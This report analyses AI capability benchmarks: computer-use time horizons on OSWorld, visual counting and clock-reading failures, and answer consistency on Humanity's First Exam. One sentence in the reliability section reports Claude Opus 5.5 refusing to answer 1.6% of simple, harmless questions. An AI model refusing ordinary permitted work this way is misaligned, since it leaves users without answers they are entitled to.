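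Epoch AI had predicted in the spring that scores would pass 85% by the end of 2025. Anthropic's models had reached about that level by June 2026. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' documents that month listed GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, listed Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system of any kind at 90.2%.

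Models have therefore passed the human baseline by a wide margin, but that baseline is low. On tasks that took longer than three minutes, the students succeeded only half the time. The baseline dates from 2024, and XLANG Lab reused it for the repaired test without measuring people again. The old instructions or scripts may have caused some of the students' failures, and someone who uses these programs every day would probably do better.

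The successor test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), also from XLANG Lab, has 108 much longer tasks, such as assembling an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails. They take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only 20.6% of them, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

Task length alone could explain most of this drop. If every task had the median length and the slope were again 0.6, Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld-Verified would imply a horizon of about 17 minutes and predict a score of 18% on tasks of 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5's score would imply a horizon of 12 minutes and predict 14%. Task lengths vary widely in both tests, so the close match between predicted and actual scores is partly luck. Still, it suggests that a horizon measured on two-minute computer tasks can predict performance on much longer tasks of the same kind reasonably well.

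The time a task takes people is a poorer guide to individual tasks. Among tasks that take people under 30 minutes, *OSWorld 2.0* classes only 11.1% as easy for models and 44.4% as hard. These shares match one-ninth and four-ninths, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks. One obstacle in the benchmark is a pop-up advertisement that keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, but a model that works from screenshots may correctly identify the close button and still miss it, because the advertisement has moved by the time the model clicks.

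Scores have continued to rise. A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, lists that model at 89.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5% on part of OSWorld 2.1, an updated version. These are partial scores, which give credit for each completed step. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts the share of tasks on which every check passes. The two measures can differ widely. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% when it fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

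### Where human time fails as a measure

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are harder for models. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (a slope below 0.25).

Video-MME failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths in these two groups were one minute and 45 minutes, the slope would be only about 0.14. By METR's extrapolation, the model's accuracy would not fall below 50% until videos exceeded 1,000 minutes. That is not evidence that the model could do 16 hours of human work.

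One problem is that a video's length is not the time a person needs to answer a question about it, since people can skip through to find the answer. METR also tried a test that records how much of each video is relevant to the question. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions, and each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. METR suspects that a longer video does not add steps to the reasoning. For example, working out what someone picked up takes much the same reasoning in a ten-minute clip as in a ten-second one.

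Price was no better at predicting success on SWE-Lancer, which *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes as a set of over 1,400 real freelance programming jobs with total payouts of $1 million. METR found no significant relationship between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR, because the work resembles other software benchmarks on which human time does predict success. A client's budget or hurry might affect the price without making the code any harder to write, though METR did not test that explanation.

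Even on suitable benchmarks, the link between task length and difficulty can weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, longer questions seemed harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but the link was weak for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which METR's formula ignores. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum analysis, argues that the hard tasks at each length lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. It therefore estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

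### Why a one-hour horizon did not automate email

By early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, so Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own. Its "ten-minute AGI" argument is that if AI could do most tasks that take people ten minutes, or even an hour, far more everyday work should already have been automated.

Two of its reasons are the differences between fields and the high reliability that real work requires. The third is that real tasks come bundled together. A model can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but it can't give the right answer without being told whether the recipient wants the job or is free on Thursday. Similarly, following up on a conversation requires knowing what the two people discussed. Someone who already has this background may need only two minutes to write the email,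 but that measurement leaves out everything they learned beforehand.

Automating every one-second task would not automate the whole economy. Any long job can in principle be cut into short pieces, but each piece then depends on the others, and someone has to supply the context and work out which piece went wrong.

Epoch AI says it cannot tell how much each reason matters. Poor access to calendars and past messages is as much a limit of the setup as of the model, and companies can partly fix it. More recent evidence suggests that better models have not closed the gap. Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

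### Which fields get a benchmark

The comparison between fields has its own selection problem. METR warned that researchers may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress within months. A study of existing benchmarks would then find rapid growth almost everywhere, as METR's did, even if models were not improving in fields that nobody had tried to measure. METR also shared Scholl's concern that benchmark tasks tend to be easier than real work in the same field.

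A field can change quickly once it has a popular test. On OSWorld, the best score rose from 12% to 90% in a little over two years. In July 2025, XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success mainly to large amounts of data from people using computers, which suggests that developers had put considerable effort into computer use.

Much human work has not received this attention. METR pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks mostly leave out. It also measured very few fields with time horizons as short as OSWorld's, so it could not tell whether fields where models lag usually catch up.

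## Visual perception: clocks, counting and hidden blocks

Missed clicks may explain some failures on desktop tasks, but models also make mistakes when they only have to answer a question about a picture. A vision-language model, also called a multimodal large language model (MLLM), takes images as well as text and answers in text. Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, showed one such model a photograph of an aerobatic display. It correctly described red, white and blue jets leaving coloured smoke trails but counted seven jets when there were eight.

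### HumanSightBench: pictures that three people could all read

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test of 2,876 short questions about pictures. Its seven categories cover counting and locating things, recognising objects and actions, telling similar patterns apart, following lines and outlines, judging direction, reading text, and reading shapes and charts.

The researchers checked that people could answer the questions before filtering the questions by model results. Three adults tried each question, with a limit of 60 seconds and without seeing any model's answers. They could zoom in on the picture but not edit it. The researchers normally kept a question only if all three adults answered it correctly and none found it ambiguous. They also rejected questions that had more than one reasonable answer, required specialist knowledge or could be answered without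 the picture.

After these checks, they removed questions that models found easy. They do not say how many they removed or which models they used, so nobody can work out how models would have done on the full set. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% on the filtered set, the highest of the eight models tested. If they removed as many questions as they kept, and GPT-6 Astra could answer all the removed ones, it would have scored about 83% on the full set.

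That score is pass@3, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in three attempts. GPT-6 Astra reached 92.6% on recognising grid patterns and 89.9% on recognising shapes, but only 27.5% on the 131 counting questions, where no other model did better. Since pass@3 requires only one correct answer in three, its score for single attempts at counting can't be higher than 27.5% and is probably lower.

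One of the counting questions asks how many rings in a picture are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. This question may not be easy for people. Unless the layout offers a shortcut, a reviewer would have to count nearly two rings a second to finish in time.

### Spatial-IQ: counting blocks in a stack

*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) takes its main task from an intelligence test for children. The task is to count the identical boxes or cans in a picture of a stack, including any hidden ones that must be there to hold up the ones above. A simulator generated the stacks, which are at most four objects wide, deep and high.

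The human baseline comes from staff annotators at the chip company NVIDIA, who answered the same 3,000 questions as the models. They worked in blocks of 100, each starting with three practice questions that showed the correct answer. This gave them more practice than someone seeing the puzzle for the first time.

| | Typed answer | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7% | 20.2% |
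| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 20.7% |

All eight models in the study scored between 19.5% and 20.7% with five options, where guessing gives 20%, even though the typed answers show that they could sometimes count the blocks. If Qwen3.5-27B knew the total 17.7% of the time and guessed on the other questions, it should have scored about 34%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above chance with fewer options, about 38% with four and 49% with three. Something about the five-option version must have hurt the models, so the typed answers are a better measure of the gap, which is still more than 60 percentage points.

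Rim and colleagues adjusted the mix of stack sizes after trying the task on leading models, to avoid too many stacks that every model or no model could count, but they did not select individual pictures based on model failures. The most common size is about 11 objects. On stacks of four to eight objects, people were right 95.5% of the time and the models 31.5% on average. On stacks of 26 or more, the figures were 69.1% and 1.0%. A different mix of sizes would have changed the overall scores a great deal, but people were far ahead at every size.

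### Reading clocks

ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 analog clocks with 36 different faces. In its first results, in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. People read 89.1% correctly. Most of the test is private.

A later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-VL first at 39.4%. By April 2026 the top score was 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rounds may not be strictly comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 13.3% to 18.9% between the first two, but that difference is too small to account for the whole improvement.

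The choice of clocks also matters. The Decoder mentions an earlier Chinese study in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on tasks that included reading clocks and gauges. A year later, much newer models did far worse on ClockBench, so at least one of the two tests is a poor measure of how well models read clocks in general.

To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, judge their angles and convert the angles into a time. In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on generated pictures of clocks showing the same time from different viewpoints and in different light. Accuracy dropped sharply under these changes.

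They also examined the numbers that models use to represent each picture internally. These numbers often differed greatly between pictures of the same time in different conditions, but were hard to tell apart for pictures of 12:00 and 12:01. This is nearly the opposite of what reading a clock requires, which is ignoring the lighting and noticing a six-degree turn of the minute hand.

### What newer models have gained

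*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) allows a longer comparison between generations of models. In October 2025, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues asked graduate students at a Swiss university to find questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. They kept 235, about a fifth of which combine a picture with a written answer. The table includes scores on these picture questions, averaged over four attempts.

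| Test | Older score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|
| ClockBench | 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 50.1% (top model, April 2026) |
| HumanSightBench, all questions | 37.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| HumanSightBench, counting | 10.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 27.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Blind-Spots-Bench, picture questions | 37.8% (GPT-5) | 58.7% (GPT-5.5) |

Every gap in the table has narrowed, but some of the gain on Blind-Spots-Bench may come from how the students chose questions. They mainly wrote questions that two chatbots of the time would answer wrongly. A question that one model gets wrong through bad luck or a quirk will often be easier for the next model, even if its vision is no better. The best score on the picture questions was 66.9%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model exceeded 57% on the 21 counting questions. Santelmo and colleagues did not test people, so the size of the remaining gap is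 unknown.

*StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested slightly newer models on a similar hidden-block task, asking for the total number of cubes in each of 300 generated drawings of cube towers. GPT-5.5 was right on 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 18.7%, while 30 adults averaged 68.8% on a set of 20. The drawings differ from those in Spatial-IQ, so GPT-5.5's higher score is not evidence that it improved on GPT-5.4. Lin also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent GPT-5.5 the pictures in low detail, so both models might score higher with other settings.

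GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, made few mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, which includes counting questions. The HumanSightBench scores may therefore already understate what the best models can do.

### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model works with tokens, which are small pieces of text converted into lists of numbers. A vision-language model must also convert pictures into tokens. It usually does this with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a token. The tokens then exchange information through attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of the others. The language model receives the resulting image tokens with the question and writes its answer.

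This works well for recognising a scene, because many squares contain clues to the same answer. Counting is more error-prone, because the model has to separate the objects, keep track of which ones it has included and add them up, and a small error at any step makes the answer wrong.

The grid doesn't follow the edges of objects, so it may split one object between several squares. Che and colleagues tested the effect by training small vision transformers on pictures of black discs 14 pixels across, using a grid of 16-pixel squares. After each pass through the training data, they checked whether a simple classifier could determine the number of discs from the network's output.

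When every disc lay in the middle of its own square, the classifier counted perfectly after one training pass, because the number of discs equaled the number of occupied squares. It took nine passes when the discs were in random positions and 14 when they lay across the edges of squares. All three networks ended at 100% accuracy, so splitting objects across squares slowed learning but didn't prevent it.

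A vision transformer was right 97.7% of the time on pictures of one to three coloured polygons, but only 80.6% of the time on pictures of four to ten. A convolutional network, an older design whose overlapping filters combine neighbouring parts of a picture, learned the task much faster.

Rim and colleagues tested separation in a different way, by giving every block in a stack its own colour, which makes it much easier to see where one block ends and the next begins. Three models' scores rose from 14.3–16.5% to 21.5–24.3%. Difficulty separating the blocks was therefore part of the problem, but the models still got more than three quarters of the totals wrong.

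A person counting a large group might keep track by pointing at each object or working along the rows. Su and colleagues looked at models' written working for the ring question and found lists of coordinates that led to wrong totals, which changed from one attempt to the next. The models appeared to be measuring the picture, but unreliably. Lin found a related problem when models counted connected grey regions in 10 by 10 grids. Some answers included the correct rule for connecting squares but then joined or split the regions wrongly. GPT-5.5 got 28.3% of these grids right, compared with 64.3% for people.

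**Adding up.** Attention takes averages, and an average is an awkward way to represent a total. Che and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which each object fills exactly one of M image tokens, and an object token gets r times as much weight as a background token. The share of attention that goes to n objects is:

A(n) = n × r / (M + n × (r − 1))

Suppose there are 100 tokens and r is 10. With one object, A is 9.2%, and a second object raises it to 16.9%. Going from 20 objects to 21 raises A only from 71.4% to 72.7%, an increase about six times smaller. The rest of the network has to detect this small difference reliably to get the exact count. Real models have many layers and many sets of attention weights, so this is a plausible cause of errors on large counts, not a measured one.

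The models have much more trouble getting the numbers from the picture than doing arithmetic with them. When Rim and colleagues gave three models the correct answers to the intermediate steps, such as the number of visible blocks, the models' accuracy on the total rose from 14–18% to 77–81%.

### Longer reasoning

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL. Reasoning improved results on mathematical problems with pictures by 6.1% on average, but it lowered results on counting objects by 4.8%. The drop in counting suggests that models don't miscount simply because they answer too hastily.

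Jin and colleagues also studied models trained to reason at length. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and marked expressions of doubt about the model's logic and about its reading of the picture. Doubts about logic became more frequent up to the middle and then declined, while doubts about the picture declined from the start. As the text grew longer, the models' attention also shifted toward their own words and away from the image. A wrong count near the beginning could then remain uncorrected through many careful steps. When the researchers covered an essential part of a picture, the models' responses contained more doubt, but the models usually answered anyway.

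These models are now old, but the ClockBench leaderboard shows a similar pattern in somewhat newer ones. The version of Qwen3-VL that answers without long reasoning scored 39.4%, while the version trained to reason first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting. The versions also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the whole cause of the lower scores.

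Reasoning can even make a wrong answer more likely when a picture contains something unexpected. One HumanSightBench task is to copy the letters in a comic-style speech bubble, which contains the made-up word "cirto". In all three attempts, GPT-6 Astra and three other models each read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", which is a sensible guess about what the bubble ought to contain.

More reasoning should help more if the model can return to the picture while it reasons, for example by enlarging part of it. Jin and colleagues suggest that this approach is promising and cite OpenAI's o3, which could already do this in 2025. Their results don't show how many counting errors it would fix.

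### Image size and test settings

Low resolution could explain some errors, particularly with small text or crowded objects. Su and colleagues sent some models the original pictures and others reduced versions. GPT-6 Astra received the originals and still scored only 27.5% on counting, so full-size pictures alone don't solve the problem. Seed-Evolving and Qwen-3.8-Max received reduced pictures and scored 26.0% and 22.9%. Because each model saw only one size, these scores don't measure the effect of the reduction.

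Spatial-IQ gives better evidence that the pictures were clear enough. In the same images, the five strongest models counted the horizontal layers correctly between 63% and 77% of the time, but the visible objects less than 20% of the time.

The answer format affected people's scores as well as models'. One part of Spatial-IQ shows two views of a stack and asks which objects are visible in one view but not the other. People were right about 46% of the time when they had to type the number of such objects, but about 97% of the time when they could choose among five coloured pictures. The typed version alone would greatly understate how well people can do this task. People did well at block counting in both formats, so the gap between people and models on that task does not depend on the choice of format.

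The instructions may also have put models at a disadvantage. Rim and colleagues told them to use as few words as possible, and Lin required answers without any working. When Lin later asked for an explanation on 30 towers, GPT-5.5 scored 30.0%, about the same as before. Being able to write out its working did not solve the problem, at least for that model.

### Targeted training

Training can greatly reduce these failures. Rim and colleagues trained a 2025 model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to work through the visible and hidden blocks before giving a total, and then rewarded it for correct totals. Its accuracy on new stacks rose from 2.9% to 62.6%. A smaller version, trained only on simulated pictures, improved from 4% to 38% on 50 photographs of real boxes. The test was small, but it suggests that some of the skill carries over from simulated pictures to real ones.

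A higher score does not always mean that a model has learned the skill as a person understands it. In another experiment, the researchers trained the same large model on the totals alone, and it scored 40.1%. But it never answered correctly when asked how many layers a stack had, and on 88% of questions about parts of a stack, it gave the total instead. This may be partly because it had been trained to respond to any stack with a total. Still, someone who saw only the 40.1% score would think the model understood the stacks much better than its other answers suggest.

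Che and colleagues tried to fix how Qwen3-VL-8B counts. They added a small component that lets neighbouring image tokens share information, and trained it together with a few of the model's existing parts. Accuracy on a set of real photographs rose from 65.5% to 75.2%, but a standard retraining method reached 73.9% on the same examples without the new component. Most of the gain on photographs therefore came from training on counting examples, which suggests that the model's design was not the main obstacle there.

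Training also helped with clocks and gauges. Hu and colleagues taught a model to represent pictures of the same reading similarly, and gave it partial reward for near misses, with more for closer answers. The trained model's accuracy still fell as the viewpoint or lighting became more difficult, but more slowly.

A lack of suitable training explains much of these models' weakness, and none of them was permanently unable to see. As with computer use, developers can add that training once they know about a weakness, but test scores may then improve faster than everyday performance if the training pictures look like the test pictures.

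### Puzzles and everyday seeing

The objection that these tests are artificial is partly right. Few people need to count 106 matching rings or work out how many blocks a drawing hides. In HumanSightBench, 70.9% of the questions are about reading text, shapes or charts, and 300 involve text in less common languages. Only 45 of the 2,876 questions cover basic recognition, actions, the state of objects or how they relate, which are probably closer to what people do when they look around a room. GPT-6 Astra answered nine of the ten basic recognition questions correctly. The test has too few of these questions to measure this kind of seeing well.

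Models score higher when counting objects in ordinary photographs. Che and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from 2025, on two sets of photographs with two to ten objects to count. Before any extra training, it got 65.5% right on one set and 89.8% on the other. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, got only 27.5% right on the counting questions in HumanSightBench, even with three attempts at each. Much of that difference must come from the choice of pictures, since the benchmark's developers removed questions that were easy for models and kept some with very large counts.

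An error rate of 10% to 35% on pictures with at most ten objects is high for such a simple task, and other items in these tests have obvious uses. One HumanSightBench question is how many eggs three trays can hold. A warehouse robot may need to identify which boxes are supporting others before it moves one. Hu and colleagues mention meter reading and industrial inspection, where a model has to read a dial correctly in poor light or from an awkward angle. In the University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*, researchers suggest that reliable clock reading could help in tools for people with visual impairments. Someone who can't see the clock would have no easy way to notice a wrong answer.

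## Humanity's First Exam: simple questions asked repeatedly

HumanSightBench counts a question as solved if a model gets it right once in three attempts. People who rely on a model's answers usually ask only once, so they need it to be right every time. Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, to measure how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. But when they had to answer four similar questions correctly four times each, they succeeded only 85.8% of the time on average.

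### Families of similar questions

The benchmark has 544 prompts, 316 of which include a picture. The prompts cover 20 subcategories, such as counting objects, sorting lists, following arrows and noticing that an event in the question never happened. They come in families of four, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants that require the same skill. The question about steaming coffee mugs belongs to a counting family.

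Another family is about coloured lettering. In one prompt, the model is given an image of a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). The other three prompts require the colours of the second letter of each word, of every vowel in a phrase, and of the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. A model that can do one of these should be able to do all four.

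Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to 18 models six times, without web search or other tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the final answers with the correct ones.

### Ceiling and reliability scores

If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, its scores on that prompt are:

pass@1 = c / 6

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if a is smaller than b. If someone picks four of the six attempts at random, pass@4 is the chance that at least one is correct and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. The general form, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on jobs like customer service, where they need to succeed consistently.

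The family scores combine the results for the four prompts:

family pass@4 = 1 − the product of the four values of (1 − pass@4)

family pass^4 = the product of the four values of pass^4

Family pass@4 is therefore the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, four per prompt. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are correct. Kelly and colleagues treat family pass@4 as a model's ceiling and family pass^4 as its reliability floor, and average both over the 136 families.

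| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The floor is strict, since one mistake in six attempts at a single prompt limits the whole family's score to 33.3%. The ceiling, family pass@4, is very lenient. A model scores 100% if it answers one of the four prompts correctly in half of its attempts, even if it always gets the other three wrong.

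### If errors were independent

Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being correct on every attempt at every prompt, and attempts are independent. The chance that four attempts are all correct is 0.97^4, or 88.5%. For 16 attempts, it is 0.97^16, or 61.4%. The table applies the same calculation to the models' actual scores.

| Model | Single attempts (pass@1) | All 16 correct, if errors were independent | All 16 correct, reported (family pass^4) |
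|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4, and even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18, scored 98.8%. The reliability scores are much further apart. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Part of that gap comes from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points.

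Every model in the table did far better over 16 attempts than it would have if its errors were independent, which means that errors cluster on certain prompts. In the extreme case, a model would always fail 3% of prompts and never fail the rest. If those bad prompts were scattered at random, a family of four prompts would have an 88.5% chance (0.97^4) of containing none of them. The top five models averaged 85.8%, much closer to this than to the 61.4% expected from independent errors.

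*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes such clustering with a correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / (s × (1 − s))

Here θ is the model's chance of answering a particular prompt correctly, and s is the average of θ over all prompts. If θ is the same for every prompt, ρ is 0. If the model gets each prompt either always right or always wrong, ρ is 1. The top five models averaged 96.9% on pass@1 and 95.5% on pass^4 for single prompts. If θ follows a beta distribution, as that paper assumes, these two averages imply a ρ of nearly 0.8.

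The scores still rely on a weaker kind of independence. *Bank-World* (2026) notes that attempts at the same task must be independent of one another for pass^k to be the chance that k new attempts all succeed. This condition allows some tasks to be much harder than others.

### Failing sometimes or always

GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts. Its scores imply that it got about 11 prompts wrong all six times, which accounts for roughly nine in ten of those errors. Inconsistency between attempts therefore explains little of its shortfall on family pass^4. For this model, the results don't support the researchers' conclusion that lack of ability is rarely the reason leading models fail these tasks. That conclusion relies on family pass@4, on which a model can get a perfect score without ever solving some of the prompts.

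Inconsistency is a bigger problem for most of the other models. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on family pass^4 comes from prompts a model always got wrong and half from prompts it got wrong only sometimes.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A user can work around random errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Repetition won't help with a question the model always gets wrong, but a user who knows which questions those are can avoid them.

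Errors can also cluster in tests of longer tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of attempts and completed 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times. If its errors were independent, it would have completed only about 0.002% of the tasks every time. Kimi-K3 was much less consistent, completing 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time.

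On Humanity's First Exam, the errors cluster much less by family. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had only one failed prompt, whereas a model that lacked a whole skill should fail several prompts in the same family. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, only slightly above the 77.4% expected if its results on the four prompts were independent.

Different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts in that family produced 11 wrong answers in total. The researchers had checked this family by hand for ambiguity and found that all four prompts followed the same logic. But people attempted only the seed prompts, so nobody knows whether they would find that variant as easy as the rest.

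Wrong answer keys could also make every model fail the same prompt. To check for this, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures. It rated about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible, too few to explain most of the failures.

### Pictures and extra reasoning

Claude Fable 5.2 also classified the causes of the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Gemini 4 Carbon classified the same failures and put the share at 72%. Only 58% of the prompts include a picture, so those prompts must have produced at least about twice as many wrong answers per prompt as the text-only ones. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

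In 8% of wrong answers to text questions, the model ignored what the question said and either solved a well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the standard answer to a riddle even though the crucial condition had changed.

Most of the models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising it from low to the maximum increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's family pass^4 from 35.3% to 67.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon's from 63.1% to 80.5%. Their family pass@4 was close to 100% at both settings. Even a little reasoning can help a lot. Gemini 3.6 Flash's family pass^4 rose from 8.0% with no reasoning to 36.6% at the low setting and 44.7% at the high one.

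More reasoning helped mostly on text tasks. With it, Gemini 4 Carbon improved from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Across the 18 models, the average gain was 28.5 points on following strict instructions and 1.9 points on counting objects. Reasoning lets a model work through a word letter by letter, but doesn't necessarily let it correct a misread picture.

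Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%, which resembles what Jin and colleagues found when older models reasoned before counting. The score covers only 51 families and has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance may explain some of the drop.

### What the selection rules out

The researchers first collected embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They used these, other lists of failures and some elementary exams to decide which skills to test, and then wrote new questions. Each seed question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise. At least one of five models had to fail it in four tries, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd, a criterion the researchers call "shock value". At least one of seven models had to fail each variant.

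Many questions that models nearly always answer correctly could still meet the requirement of at least one failure. If all five models were right 97% of the time on a question, the chance of at least one error in their 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%. This helps explain why scores are so much higher than on HumanSightBench, where the researchers removed questions that models found easy.

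Even so, we can't infer from the scores how often models fail simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues don't say how many candidate questions they dropped because every model answered them correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on the questions they kept is 2.2%. If they kept one candidate in ten, and the model would have answered all the dropped ones correctly, its error rate on the full set would be about 0.2%. If they kept half, it would be 1.1%.

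Other choices could make the test easier than everyday use. The researchers removed ambiguous questions, which people often ask. They also wanted failures that look absurd, which leaves out duller errors such as a slightly inaccurate summary. The results also depend on the mix of text and picture questions. The top nine models had family pass^4 scores of 83% to 97% for text-only families and 64% to 89% for families with pictures. A test made only of text, like METR's short software items, would have shown a smaller problem.

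The results show that even the best models of November 2026 fail some questions that most people can answer in about a minute. They are also a reasonable way to compare recent models. Sixteen of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the requirement for a model failure did not target those models in particular. But the researchers used the tested models' answers to look for faulty questions and to cut each family from five prompts to four. If they found no faulty prompt in a family, they dropped the one that models got right most often, which may have lowered the scores.

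The older GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on family pass^4, but it was one of the five models used to select the seeds, which probably lowered its score. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used to select the seeds or the variants, scored 54.2%. Selection may still have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score if it shares some of GPT-5.5's weaknesses, but selection is unlikely to explain most of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 92.4%.

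An older study found simple failures without selecting for them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised 15 benchmarks that models had nearly mastered, using random subsets of many of them. The researchers inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected errors in the answer keys and removed badly written questions. They kept the remaining questions whether or not models could answer them. On most of the revised benchmarks, no model of early 2025 got a perfect score.

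One of the questions described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models wrongly took "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method would work just as well today.

Google DeepMind launched the benchmark with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The contest should reveal more weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are.

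### How reliable are people?

People also make mistakes on these questions. They answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, which is lower than the single-attempt score of each of the top 12 models on the full set. The comparison is not exact, because people saw only the seeds, but the models scored about the same on seeds and variants.

A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers across all the candidate seeds to slips or misunderstandings rather than faulty questions. On one question about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. On another, three of the four missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

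How easily people solved a question did not predict how well models would do on it. Models averaged 89% on the 86 seeds that all four people solved and 93% on the 50 that only three solved. The gap between the models' ceiling and floor scores barely changed when the researchers counted only the families whose seeds all four people had solved. The models therefore also fail on questions that people find easy.

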